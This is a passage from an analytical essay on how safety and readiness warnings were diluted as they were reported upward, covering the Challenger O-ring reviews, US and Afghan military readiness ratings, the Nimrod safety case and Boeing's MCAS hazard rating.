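By then managers had called erosion "allowable", and the phrase "within experience base" soon followed. It meant only that something similar had happened before, and every flight with erosion enlarged the base. In February 1985 Thiokol had projected that a nozzle joint ring would lose at most 0.070 inches. The ring on 51-B then lost 0.171 inches, so the 0.075 inches lost on 61-A exceeded the projection but was within the experience base.

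Level I did hear about 51-B. Mulloy presented it in July 1985 as a problem that his project had "closed" by raising the air pressure in the leak check, a test of whether the rings had seated. The engineers had raised the pressure because, at the old level, the putty could hold the air by itself and hide a ring that was not sealing. But the Rogers Commission found no mention in the briefing that the erosion far exceeded the predicted maximum. Nobody told Moore that the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, or that all four nozzle joints already tested at that pressure had eroded. The Commission judged that Moore had been "obviously misled", though it did not think anyone had set out to deceive him.

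The entry "No 61-B flight anomalies" is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. Level I received it nine days after the booster board had heard about erosion in both nozzle joints. According to Power to Explore, Mulloy later explained that NASA had accepted and expected erosion, so it was "no longer considered an anomaly" that engineers had to resolve before the next flight. The statement was true by that definition, but anyone at Level I who did not know the definition would have assumed the seals were undamaged. Aldrich later checked the separate anomaly reports that projects had to send to Level II and found that the booster project had not logged erosion there either.

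The similar line about 61-C deserves less weight. Level I met only three days after that launch, and Marshall's boards had met before the boosters were available for inspection, so the line may have meant only that nobody had inspected them yet. For 61-A, the Commission's volumes contradict each other. *An Accident Rooted in History* states that Level I heard nothing of the damage, while Appendix H quotes the line Mulloy presented to Level I. That line mentions the nozzle erosion but not the blow-by in two field joints, the type of joint that failed on Challenger.

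### How flight 51-C shrank

Flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 after a severe cold spell. Its O-rings were at about 53°F, the lowest temperature up to then. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints and both nozzle joints. In one field joint, black soot covered 110 degrees of the circumference behind the primary ring, and heat had reached the secondary ring for the first time. A week later Mulloy sent an urgent message asking that the next flight's review recap every case of erosion and blow-by.

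He received it on 8 February. Appendix H reproduces 26 charts from that booster board. Thiokol's engineers said that cold stiffened the putty and hardened the rings, and concluded that "low temperature enhanced probability of blow-by". They also called the weather the worst temperature change in Florida's history, warned that the next flight could behave the same way, and judged the condition undesirable but acceptable. Boisjoly recalled that Mulloy objected to some of the original statements about temperature.

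Four days later, the shuttle projects board received a slightly condensed version. The appendix reproduces 18 charts from it. The remark on temperature was still in the conclusions. The Rogers Commission describes temperature as "highlighted" at this meeting, whereas Power to Explore says the presentation barely mentioned it. A single line among 18 charts could lead to either description. The summary of action items already listed the seal items as "closed".

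The appendix reproduces one chart from the centre board's meeting on 14 February and two from the Level I review on 21 February. The Commission found no mention of low temperature in the Level I charts, which cited the 41-C review for the technical case. That review took place the previous March, ten months before the cold flight. The charts also justified the risk by "redundancy", although NASA had for more than two years officially classified the field joint as having none.

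The drop from 26 charts to two is a crude measure of how much information was lost, because one chart can state the most important point more clearly than 26. The count also leaves out what Mulloy said while showing the charts. The Commission based its finding that Level I heard nothing about temperature on the documents, because it received a videotape of his Level I presentation only after publishing its main report. Robert Crippen, an astronaut who attended, remembered that Marshall had described 51-C as an anomaly but had not explained that the joint could fail without a backup.

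The assessment barely changed as it passed up the levels. Thiokol's engineers called the condition acceptable, and Level I received it as an acceptable risk. Caveats were lost, however, including one about cold. That caveat might have made no difference to the flight under review, since Thiokol itself had attributed the damage to freak weather and recommended flying. It would have mattered much more eleven months later, when forecasters predicted launch temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit, but by then Aldrich and Moore had no such warning to recall. NASA had cancelled the flight for which Marshall held these reviews, and the reviews for the launch that replaced it did not return to 51-C.

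### A constraint that Levels I and II did not know about

At NASA, a launch constraint was an open problem that should hold back a launch until engineers had fixed it or shown good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy placed one on the nozzle joint in July 1985 because of flight 51-B, then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint required him to check at each readiness review that the latest damage was still within past experience.

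Project offices had to inform Level II of launch constraints. Marshall did not report the constraint on the seals, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of it or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's last flight. Level II had also limited what it heard by relaxing its reporting rules in 1983, because it thought an "operational" shuttle needed less paperwork. Under the new rules, Level III no longer had to report most problems confined to its own hardware. The Rogers Commission found that the distribution of Marshall's monthly problem lists for 1984 and 1985 included only one copy for Houston, which went to an engineer in flight control.

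The constraint then disappeared from Marshall's own records. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked why, Brian Russell of Thiokol answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Russell believed Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear items that had been open for a long time. Mulloy testified that he had refused the request and that staff had entered the closure by mistake. Quality officers normally reminded the boards of open problems, but gave no reminder this time because their system listed this one as closed. Challenger flew without any record of the constraint or of a waiver.

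The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a field joint. Knowing about the constraint would have shown Aldrich that the manager responsible for the boosters had a formal reason to hold each launch, though it would not have warned him about cold weather. That reason is difficult to reconcile with Mulloy's report of "No Major Problems or Issues" to Level I on 15 January.

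### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. They raised their concern with Marshall in a conference call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, thought they were asking for a delay. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the office and was also on the call, thought they were only raising questions that needed examination. Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich.

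A larger conference began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by this reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy doubted that temperature was the cause, since 61-A had blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on 51-C had been far worse, but admitted he could not quantify his concern.

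Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launch, arguing that the data were inconclusive and the rings had enough safety margin. When Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

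Thiokol's formal position thus left out its engineers' dissent. At Marshall, motor engineer Ben Powers told his superior that he supported Thiokol's engineers "100 percent", but his superior did not tell Hardy, and Powers thought it was not his place to go over his superior's head. At the launch site, however, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative, told Mulloy and Reinartz face to face that he would cancel the launch, so they knew that at least one important person at the contractor still objected.

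At about 11:30 p.m. the two men telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the booster recovery ships and ice on the launch pad, but did not mention the seals. Reinartz later confirmed to a member of the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II. Mulloy defended the decision. He argued that this was a Level III issue that Level III had resolved, that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, and that projects settled many problems without taking them to Aldrich or Moore.

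William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard a summary at 5 a.m. He testified that he had learned that some people at Thiokol were concerned and had initially recommended against launching below 53°F, but that the agreed conclusion was that there was no problem. He said he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed the flight. Lucas was outside the chain that decided on launches. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told Rogers that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

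### Was communication the main failure?

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall for tending to resolve serious problems internally rather than report them upward.

Four months later, the House Committee on Science and Technology reached a different conclusion in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). The committee agreed that Marshall should have passed on the warning about cold, and it found that Reinartz may have violated NASA's review policy. But it concluded that the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top NASA and contractor personnel, rather than poor communication. It found that information about the joint and its earlier troubles "had been presented to all levels of Shuttle management". The committee also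 worried that NASA's internal system circulated too much information, with too little indication of what was important.

A briefing at headquarters on 19 August 1985 is the best test of these two views. Level I had asked for it after 51-B, outside the readiness reviews, and Thiokol and Marshall presented the history of the seals in detail. Five of 111 primary rings in field joints had eroded, and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. The presenters rated the field joint as the highest concern because the secondary ring might not seal if the primary leaked, and they called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical". They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on a better joint, which would take 27 months.

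Headquarters let flights continue after the briefing, and the next shuttle launched eight days later. The Rogers Commission itself found the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before that flight. This is strong evidence for the House committee's view on erosion. Level I had been told about the history, the mechanism and the lack of a backup, so the phrases "allowable" and "within experience base" cannot fully explain why it let flights continue. However, the briefing bypassed Level II, and Aldrich later complained that neither headquarters nor Marshall had involved his office.

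The headquarters briefing was thorough except on the most relevant point, the effect of cold on the seals. In early 1985 Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, Boisjoly recalls that Thiokol's engineering managers considered the data too sensitive to release. Thiokol nevertheless sent the results to Marshall on 9 August, ten days before the headquarters briefing, but the briefing left them out. *Power to Explore* adds that Marshall "evidently" had Thiokol delete a sentence warning that low temperatures aggravated the sealing problem.

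Boisjoly gave his strongest warning on 31 July, when he wrote to Lund that a field joint might fail with loss of life. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the Commission.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses "normalization of deviance" for the process by which NASA's engineers and managers repeatedly redefined unexpected damage as normal and acceptable. Her explanation does not depend on anyone hiding bad news, because the warnings were hard to recognize when they arrived. Some were mixed, because a clean flight might follow a bad one, as two flights with no erosion followed 41-D. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, as with the cold before 51-C. Eventually the warnings became routine, and repeated damage seemed to show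 that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

Vaughan's second concept, "structural secrecy", describes how the organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem from senior officials, even when they knew that it existed. These officials depended on the project groups for both the data and the interpretation, and each review started from the previous level's conclusion. In Vaughan's account, the readiness reviews therefore "ratified" flying with erosion when they were supposed to challenge it. Vaughan also applies this explanation to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

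This fits the table well, especially the change from figures to "experience base". It also explains how Mulloy could report no anomalies without thinking that he was concealing one. *Power to Explore* supports this, since it attributes Marshall's silences to confidence in the joint rather than a conspiracy. But Vaughan's claim that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history seems too strong. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that he would have insisted on a new design in 1982 if he had known that the seal had no backup. Both men were speaking after the accident, but the evidence that Aldrich did not know about the constraint includes the distribution lists as well as memory.

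Engineers and managers also disagreed about how safe the shuttle was. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. These estimates covered the whole vehicle, so they don't show what happened to the warnings about the seals. They do show that two people could both accept the word "acceptable" while holding very different estimates of the risk, and none of the phrases in the table would have revealed the difference.

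Some of the knowledge that might have stopped the launch did not exist at any level. On the night before the launch, the managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. When the flights without damage are included, the field joints had trouble on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Nobody at Thiokol or Marshall had made that comparison, so no reporting rule could have brought it to Moore. The House committee's criticism of the technical work is hard to rebut on this point.

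Reinartz's silence is the clearest case for the Commission's view. NASA had already called off the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, and Lucas could not recall ever knowingly overriding a contractor's decision on whether to launch. If Thiokol's original "no" had reached Aldrich and stood, it would very probably have caused another delay. Telling Aldrich only the outcome might not have delayed the launch, because by 11:30 p.m. Thiokol officially supported launching. He would have needed to hear that the company had reversed itself within the past hour or so, and that McDonald still wanted to stop the launch.

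## Do military readiness ratings stay accurate as commands forward them?

NASA's reviews before Challenger each dealt with one launch, but military units report their readiness every month, whether or not a deployment is planned. The Center for Public Integrity counted 6,000 Army units and 350 Marine Corps units that did so. The information went to Congress, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others. Officials at those levels cannot read thousands of explanations, so they depend heavily on the ratings.

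### How a US unit gets its category

Under the Army's long-standing rules, a battalion commander starts with measured levels, from 1 (best) to 4, in four areas: personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition and training. For personnel, a unit with at least 90 per cent of its required soldiers available is at level 1, and a unit with less than 70 per cent is at level 4. The unit's overall category, from C-1 to C-4, is the lowest of the four levels. A C-1 unit has the people, equipment and training for its full wartime mission, while a C-4 unit needs more of them before it can undertake that mission. The commander may raise or lower the overall category, but must explain the change in writing. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 rating of "fair chance" had no comparable definition.

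Taking the lowest level stops a unit from offsetting poor training with a full car park. It does not stop a shortage from disappearing within one area. Suppose a battalion needs 500 soldiers and has 460, or 92 per cent, which puts it at level 1 for personnel. Fourteen of the 40 missing soldiers are medics, and the battalion needs 20 medics, so it has six. If the other three areas are also at level 1, the battalion is C-1 with less than a third of its medics. Its commander could lower the category or mention the medics in a comment. If the commander does neither, the brigade headquarters sees only a unit ready for war. (The Army guards against this for a unit's most important equipment, such as its tanks, by counting it separately.)

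The category also hides differences between units. A battalion at level 3 in training and level 1 in the other three areas gets the same C-3 rating as a battalion at level 3 in all four. The first may need a month on a training range, while the second may need a year of deliveries and recruits.

### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined these ratings for decades. In 1998, GAO's *Military Readiness* reviewed the Defense Department's quarterly summaries to Congress. The summaries accurately reflected the briefings given to senior officials but were too aggregated to show problems in individual units or commands. The detail had therefore been lost earlier, at lower levels of reporting. The review process also depended heavily on commanders' judgement. GAO (2003) noted that in 1998 it had found the summaries "vague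 and ineffective as oversight tools".

In 1999, Congress asked for a new readiness reporting system with timely, objective and accurate data. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2009) found that the Defense Department had worked on the system for seven years and committed about $96.5 million to it, but had fielded only some of its capabilities.

In 2011 GAO found that the Army had required all units recently home from deployment to report C-5, a set category that marked them as recently returned, instead of their actual readiness. GAO judged that decision-makers therefore lacked a complete picture of units they might need in an emergency. A returning battalion that could have deployed again looked the same as one that had left most of its equipment behind. The Army later dropped the practice, and according to GAO, units now report their actual level and use a separate field for their place in the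 deployment cycle. For the 2011 audit, GAO also visited 33 Army and 20 Marine Corps units and found that they were reporting some areas inconsistently.

Errors can also enter in a unit's original report, before any command forwards it. According to Defense Daily, auditors found that the Marine Corps aviation squadrons they checked generally overstated their aircraft counts by one to three, and that four commanders had misreported whether their squadrons had the right equipment. An error of two or three aircraft matters a good deal in a squadron that has only about a dozen.

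In April 2021 GAO compared readiness ratings across the whole force. It found that readiness had risen on the ground and fallen at sea between fiscal years 2017 and 2019, with mixed results in the air, in space and in cyber operations (Defense One, 2021). The comparison helps identify trends, but it is weak evidence of whether any particular rating was right, because it is based on the ratings themselves.

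### Reports that their readers do not believe

Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, asked what officers report when they cannot do everything the Army requires. Both men had retired from the Army and taught at the US Army War College. An earlier War College study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, so somebody had to report either a failure or something untrue. Wong and Gerras talked with "scores" of officers, from captains at training bases to former brigade commanders, and with officers and civilians on the Army staff at the Pentagon.

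Officers usually began by denying that they had ever made a false report, but after about 20 minutes they started to hint otherwise. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that every member had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if ordered to move. A colonel's brigade had to report on Friday, so its battalions reported on Thursday and its companies on Wednesday, which meant the companies described events that had not happened yet.

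Staff officers at the Pentagon knew that much of the data they received was wrong, and some had sent in such data themselves. A reader who expects inflation can discount it only if every unit inflates by about the same amount. Otherwise, a general with two reports of "90 per cent" cannot tell which commander checked the vehicles. The officers disagreed about what they had to report truthfully. Some thought that firing a weapon by accident was too trivial to report if it was easily put right, while others thought it a serious breach of discipline.

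Wong and Gerras do not say how many people took part, how they chose them, or how many reports they estimate are false. They also did not check officers' accounts against unit records. Their claim that most Army officers routinely lie is therefore stronger than their evidence. Many of the examples concern training certificates and leave forms, and some officers said they took more care when a commander would use the information for a decision. The study is good evidence that false reporting was familiar and tolerated across several ranks, but it provides little evidence of how often readiness categories were wrong.

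Senior officers reported that when American units advised foreign forces, the readiness ratings of those forces often followed the Americans' own deployment schedule. One colonel described ratings dropping to red when a unit arrived and rising from yellow to green when it was time for the unit to leave.

### Checking the Afghan ratings against the units

The United States and its allies spent nearly two decades trying to build Afghan forces that could fight without them. From 2005 they rated Afghan units on a Capability Milestone scale from CM1, the best, to CM4. Each month, foreign mentors assessed the army battalion (*kandak*) or police district they were attached to. Regional commands collected the results and forwarded them to the joint command of ISAF, the NATO-led force, which summarized them. The Defense Department then reported ratings to the President and Congress.

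The first independent check of this system was *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog. SIGAR's auditors studied the reports and visited 18 army and police units. In March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units had the top rating.

Much of the overstatement was already in the first rating. The army's personnel score compared the number of soldiers assigned to a unit with the number authorised, regardless of how many were present. One kandak in the 205th Corps had 795 of its 796 authorised soldiers assigned, which earned it a CM1 for personnel, but only 469 were present for duty. By that count it would have been a CM3. Bati Kot, a top-rated police district, had ten vehicles and three people who could drive them, but the assessment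 counted only the vehicles. Some mentors barely saw the units they rated. One overstretched team in Kabul sometimes telephoned its police districts instead of visiting, but still submitted ratings.

Forwarding the ratings caused further problems. In December 2009, 32 of 72 police assessments did not arrive. When a report was missing, the joint command's summary could repeat the old rating, in some cases for as long as four months, without marking it as old. This was risky because, of the 31 police districts rated CM1 at some point in a one-year period, 22 fell at least one level within that period. Mentors could also produce a rating without observing many items on the police checklist, and the summaries did not mention the gaps. In October 2009, mentors in Moqur, in Ghazni Province, wrote that they saw the police there too little for the rating to be trusted. But the joint command did not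 measure mentors' access to their units, so nobody could tell how common this problem was across the country. It also did not hold the army's underlying assessments, and when SIGAR asked for two months of them, the joint command could not get a full set from the regional commands.

The police district of Baghlan-e Jadid shows how inaccurate a forwarded rating could become. It reached CM1 in August 2008 and "graduated" in June 2009, when its foreign mentors left and direct assessments stopped. The March 2010 summary still listed it as CM1, although American mentors had refused SIGAR's February request to visit because the district was not secure. An official at the joint command said that insurgents had overrun it. The original rating may have been fair in 2008, but the later levels forwarded it without its date.

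Some distortions made Afghan units look worse. In two reports to Congress in 2009, the Defense Department listed unassessed police units as CM4, the lowest level. A reader would have thought that mentors had inspected these units and found them poor.

A bad rating is hard to separate cleanly from a loss in forwarding. The first reporting level had a correct count of the 469 soldiers on duty in the 205th Corps kandak, but dropped that information when it converted the counts into a rating. Forwarding the CM1 rating to Washington unchanged would have preserved the mistake.

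The definition of CM1 also lost a condition. An order from the joint command in November 2009 defined a CM1 unit as fully capable, except that it needed coalition help with air support, medical evacuation and artillery or mortar fire. A form in use on the same date did not mention this help, and a regional command's report six weeks later defined CM1 as capable of "independent" operations. The Defense Department and ISAF also used "independent" in official statements.

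### Should commanders be able to overrule the formula?

The argument for letting commanders adjust a rating is that percentages miss factors that affect how well a unit fights. SIGAR heard of fully supplied Afghan units that corruption or poor leadership had made ineffective, and of others that fought well without all their supplies. A police mentor in Kunduz complained that the form gave a rating showing "a much higher level of competence than I am trying to report". Commanders were allowed to change ratings, and lowering this one would have made it more accurate. SIGAR recommended giving more weight to assessors' overall judgement, supported by written observations.

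The replacement system, the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool, required more of this judgement. From April 2010, advisers rated each unit overall and in 14 areas and wrote comments to justify the ratings. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) found that the instructions did not specify how detailed the comments should be. Advisers in the north commonly wrote "yes" or "no", while those in the west wrote at length and sometimes did not answer the question.

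New adviser teams also tended to rate units lower than their predecessors had. Officials said this was because the new teams lacked the earlier teams' observations. The colonel's account suggests a less charitable explanation, and both may be true. Some regional commanders began reviewing assessments to prevent rating drops without good justification, and the joint command examined every assessment in which a rating changed. It lacked the staff to review the rest. This was a reasonable way to catch erratic judgements, but an adviser who repeated last quarter's rating could expect no questions, even if the unit had got worse.

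Judgement therefore improves a rating only if the next level can see what the commander changed and why. The US system comes closer to this than the Afghan one did, because the unit's report keeps the four measured levels and the written explanation. Those details are little help to someone who receives only a count of C-1 units.

### Changing the names of the levels

The names on the new Afghan scale soon changed. The table combines information from SIGAR's 2014 audit and its *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). It leaves out the category for unassessed units and a change of colours in September 2010.

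| From | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Effective with advisors | Effective with assistance | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Barely effective | Ineffective |
| July 2010 | Independent | Effective with advisors | Effective with assistance | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Ineffective |
| October 2010 | Independent | Effective with advisors | Effective with assistance | Developing | Established |
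| August 2011 | Independent with advisors | Effective with advisors | Effective with partners | Developing with partners | Established |
| 2013 | Fully capable | Capable | Partially capable | Developing | Established |
| 2015 | Sustainable | Fully capable | Capable | Partially capable | In development |

The change that attracted the most criticism came in August 2011, when the top category went from "independent" to "independent with advisors". Johnson and Pickup (2012) explained in *Afghanistan Security*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, that an "independent" unit had to be able to carry out the full range of missions without coalition help. Under the new definition, a unit could call for coalition forces when necessary. The required level of personnel and equipment also fell from 85 to 75 per cent of the authorised number. In April 2012 the Defense Department reported 15 of 219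 army units and 39 of 435 police units in the top category. It acknowledged that the new definition and the removal of some validation requirements had contributed to the increase in top-rated units.

The Express Tribune reported that the department defended the new name as a better reflection of the changing relationship between foreign and Afghan troops. Officials at the joint command told SIGAR that the successive changes were necessary because ratings had become inflated and assessors did not understand the differences between levels. SIGAR found in 2014 that the standards for the overall rating had stayed broadly consistent and that some thresholds had risen. In July 2010, for example, the share of police required to have basic training for a third-level training score rose from a third to a half.

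Nine years later SIGAR was much harsher, writing that the military had used its assessment systems to create "the illusion of progress". That claim is easier to defend for the names of the ratings than for the standards, where the earlier audit does not support so strong a claim. "Ineffective" became "established" in October 2010, and an official who reads that a police unit is "established" has little reason to ask whether it can fight. GAO had considered the tools reliable enough for broad statements about capability.

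The drop in assessments probably distorted the trend more than the new names did. Between early 2012 and mid-2013, the number of top-rated police units fell from 65 to 64, while the number of unassessed units rose from 24 to 401 as foreign troops left. The top-rated share of the units that advisers assessed therefore rose from 19 to 55 per cent. Anyone who received only that percentage would have thought the police were improving rapidly. The army improved more, from 20 top-rated units to 93, but its number of unassessed units also rose, from 4 to 121.

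The joint command replaced the tool in July 2013 because ISAF's leaders found it hard to read, inconsistent and not useful. The World (2014) reports that by 2014 ISAF was grading whole brigades instead of their component units, and that it then classified the assessments. SIGAR's head, John Sopko, called the classification "inexplicable" and said it deprived the public of an essential measure of the war's most expensive reconstruction effort.

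### The ratings and the collapse of 2021

The Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021, after the United States had spent nearly $90 billion on them. A unit's rating in 2013 was meant to describe its condition at the time, so the collapse does not prove that the ratings had been false. According to SIGAR, the American decision to withdraw destroyed morale, and President Ashraf Ghani's frequent changes of commanders weakened the forces further. No assessment of a battalion's trucks and training could have predicted the withdrawal or the changes of commanders. SIGAR worked without access to Defense Department staff, and the department disputed some of its conclusions.

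SIGAR's criticism of the ratings was also partly wrong. It wrote in 2023 that the metrics used before 2010 had measured only inputs and outputs, which hid poor leadership and corruption. But in 2010 SIGAR had called a similar description by the Defense Department inaccurate, because assessors had also considered matters such as command and control. The ratings did consider leadership, but gave it too little weight.

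The comparison is most informative about supplies and air support. Mentors at all 18 units that SIGAR visited in 2010, including some rated CM1, reported severe supply problems. In 2021 units complained that they lacked ammunition, food and water. One definition of CM1 included the need for foreign air support, but others omitted it. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 and sharply reduced them after its agreement with the Taliban in February 2020. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft on site. Assessors had known about both dependencies for more than a decade, and a unit with either one could still hold the top rating.

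## What is lost when contractors and regulators rely on each other's sign-offs?

The mentors and commands that rated Afghan units belonged to one coalition, and each level could ask the one below for its working papers. A customer or regulator often finds it harder to check a contractor's assessment. It may lack the right to see the papers, the staff to read them or the expertise to judge them, so it relies on the contractor's signature. The contractor knows the product best but also has the most to lose from an unfavourable assessment.

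NASA's trust in Sapa's test certificates was an extreme case, because the supplier had falsified the results. With the Nimrod aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX and TSB bank's new computer system, people at the contractors had written down unwelcome findings, and inquiries later established how far they had been passed on.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Investigators thought fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) concentrated on the aircraft's safety case.

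A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. The people who write it list the ways the system could cause harm, called hazards. For each hazard, they estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, and describe the design features, tests or procedures that keep the risk low enough. A hazard is "closed" once this work is done and "open" until then. The conclusion depends on every hazard, because one uncontrolled fire risk can make the system unsafe even if the other 99 hazards are closed.

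Engineers normally build up a safety case as they design a system, but the Nimrod had been flying for some 30 years before anyone wrote one. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew up the case, and QinetiQ, a defence research company, acted as independent adviser.

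According to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE did not finish its part, leaving 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent "unclassified", meaning that it had not rated the risk. The two groups overlapped, and both included Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot-air duct.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task and they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately withheld from them how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ could have learned this from BAE's reports, but Haddon-Cave found that it had supported the sign-off without reading them. The project team signed as well, and the ministry believed it had a completed safety case for a safe aircraft.

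The handover explains only part of the failure. The project team later reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and rated the duct fire (H73) as "tolerable", so at least one level above BAE considered the hazard and misjudged it. A duct of the same kind had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to an assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. According to Bruxelles2 (2009), the review concluded that this belief had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. People at NASA had expressed a similar belief about the shuttle's seals with the phrase "within experience base". People who are sure of the answer have little reason to read the evidence for it, and each organisation seemed to treat the Nimrod's record as a reason not to check the others. Even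 so, the safety case did produce a list that showed H73 was unfinished, and anyone who had looked through the report for fire hazards could have asked why.

In its first reply, BAE stressed that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ asked for time to digest the review and promised to learn from it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). BAE's point is fair about the fire, but the company had left the hazards open whatever started it. BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in its safety work between 2001 and 2004, and apologised for them, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

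### The hazard rating of MCAS

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing had added to the flight controls, then repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

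The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, to check parts of a design on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that report from interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

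Manufacturers grade each possible failure by its consequences. FAA guidance defines a "catastrophic" failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and does not allow a single component's failure to cause one. The next grade down is "hazardous". If Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have let the software depend on one sensor at a time.

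Two Boeing test pilots faced an unwanted activation in a simulator during a wind-up turn, a steep manoeuvre that the FAA requires in certification tests. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the condition catastrophic. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer asked both pilots whether "hazardous" was the right rating, or whether the company should choose "catastrophic" on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

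Boeing chose "hazardous" for that manoeuvre and the lower grade "major" for ordinary flight. It recorded its reasoning in an internal coordination sheet, issued in six versions between July 2015 and June 2018. The "hazardous" rating applied if pilots were trained to recognise the problem and worked as a team. In the sheets, Boeing gave four seconds as a typical reaction time and noted that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. If the two pilots in the 2012 email were the only ones tested, "typical" overstated the evidence, because only one of them had reacted in four seconds.

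The finding and its caveat therefore remained in writing for years. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the sheets. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the sheets with the agency. The committee acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share them.

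The finding did not reach the top of Boeing's own program either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a redesign of MCAS on 30 March 2016. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known about the slow reaction, the dependence on a single sensor or the software's ability to activate repeatedly.

### What the FAA knew

The redesign let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of an international panel of regulators, adds that Boeing did not update the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the expansion. As with the Joint Chiefs' "fair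 chance", the grade stayed in use after the plan it described had changed.

A few hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the crew's operations manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

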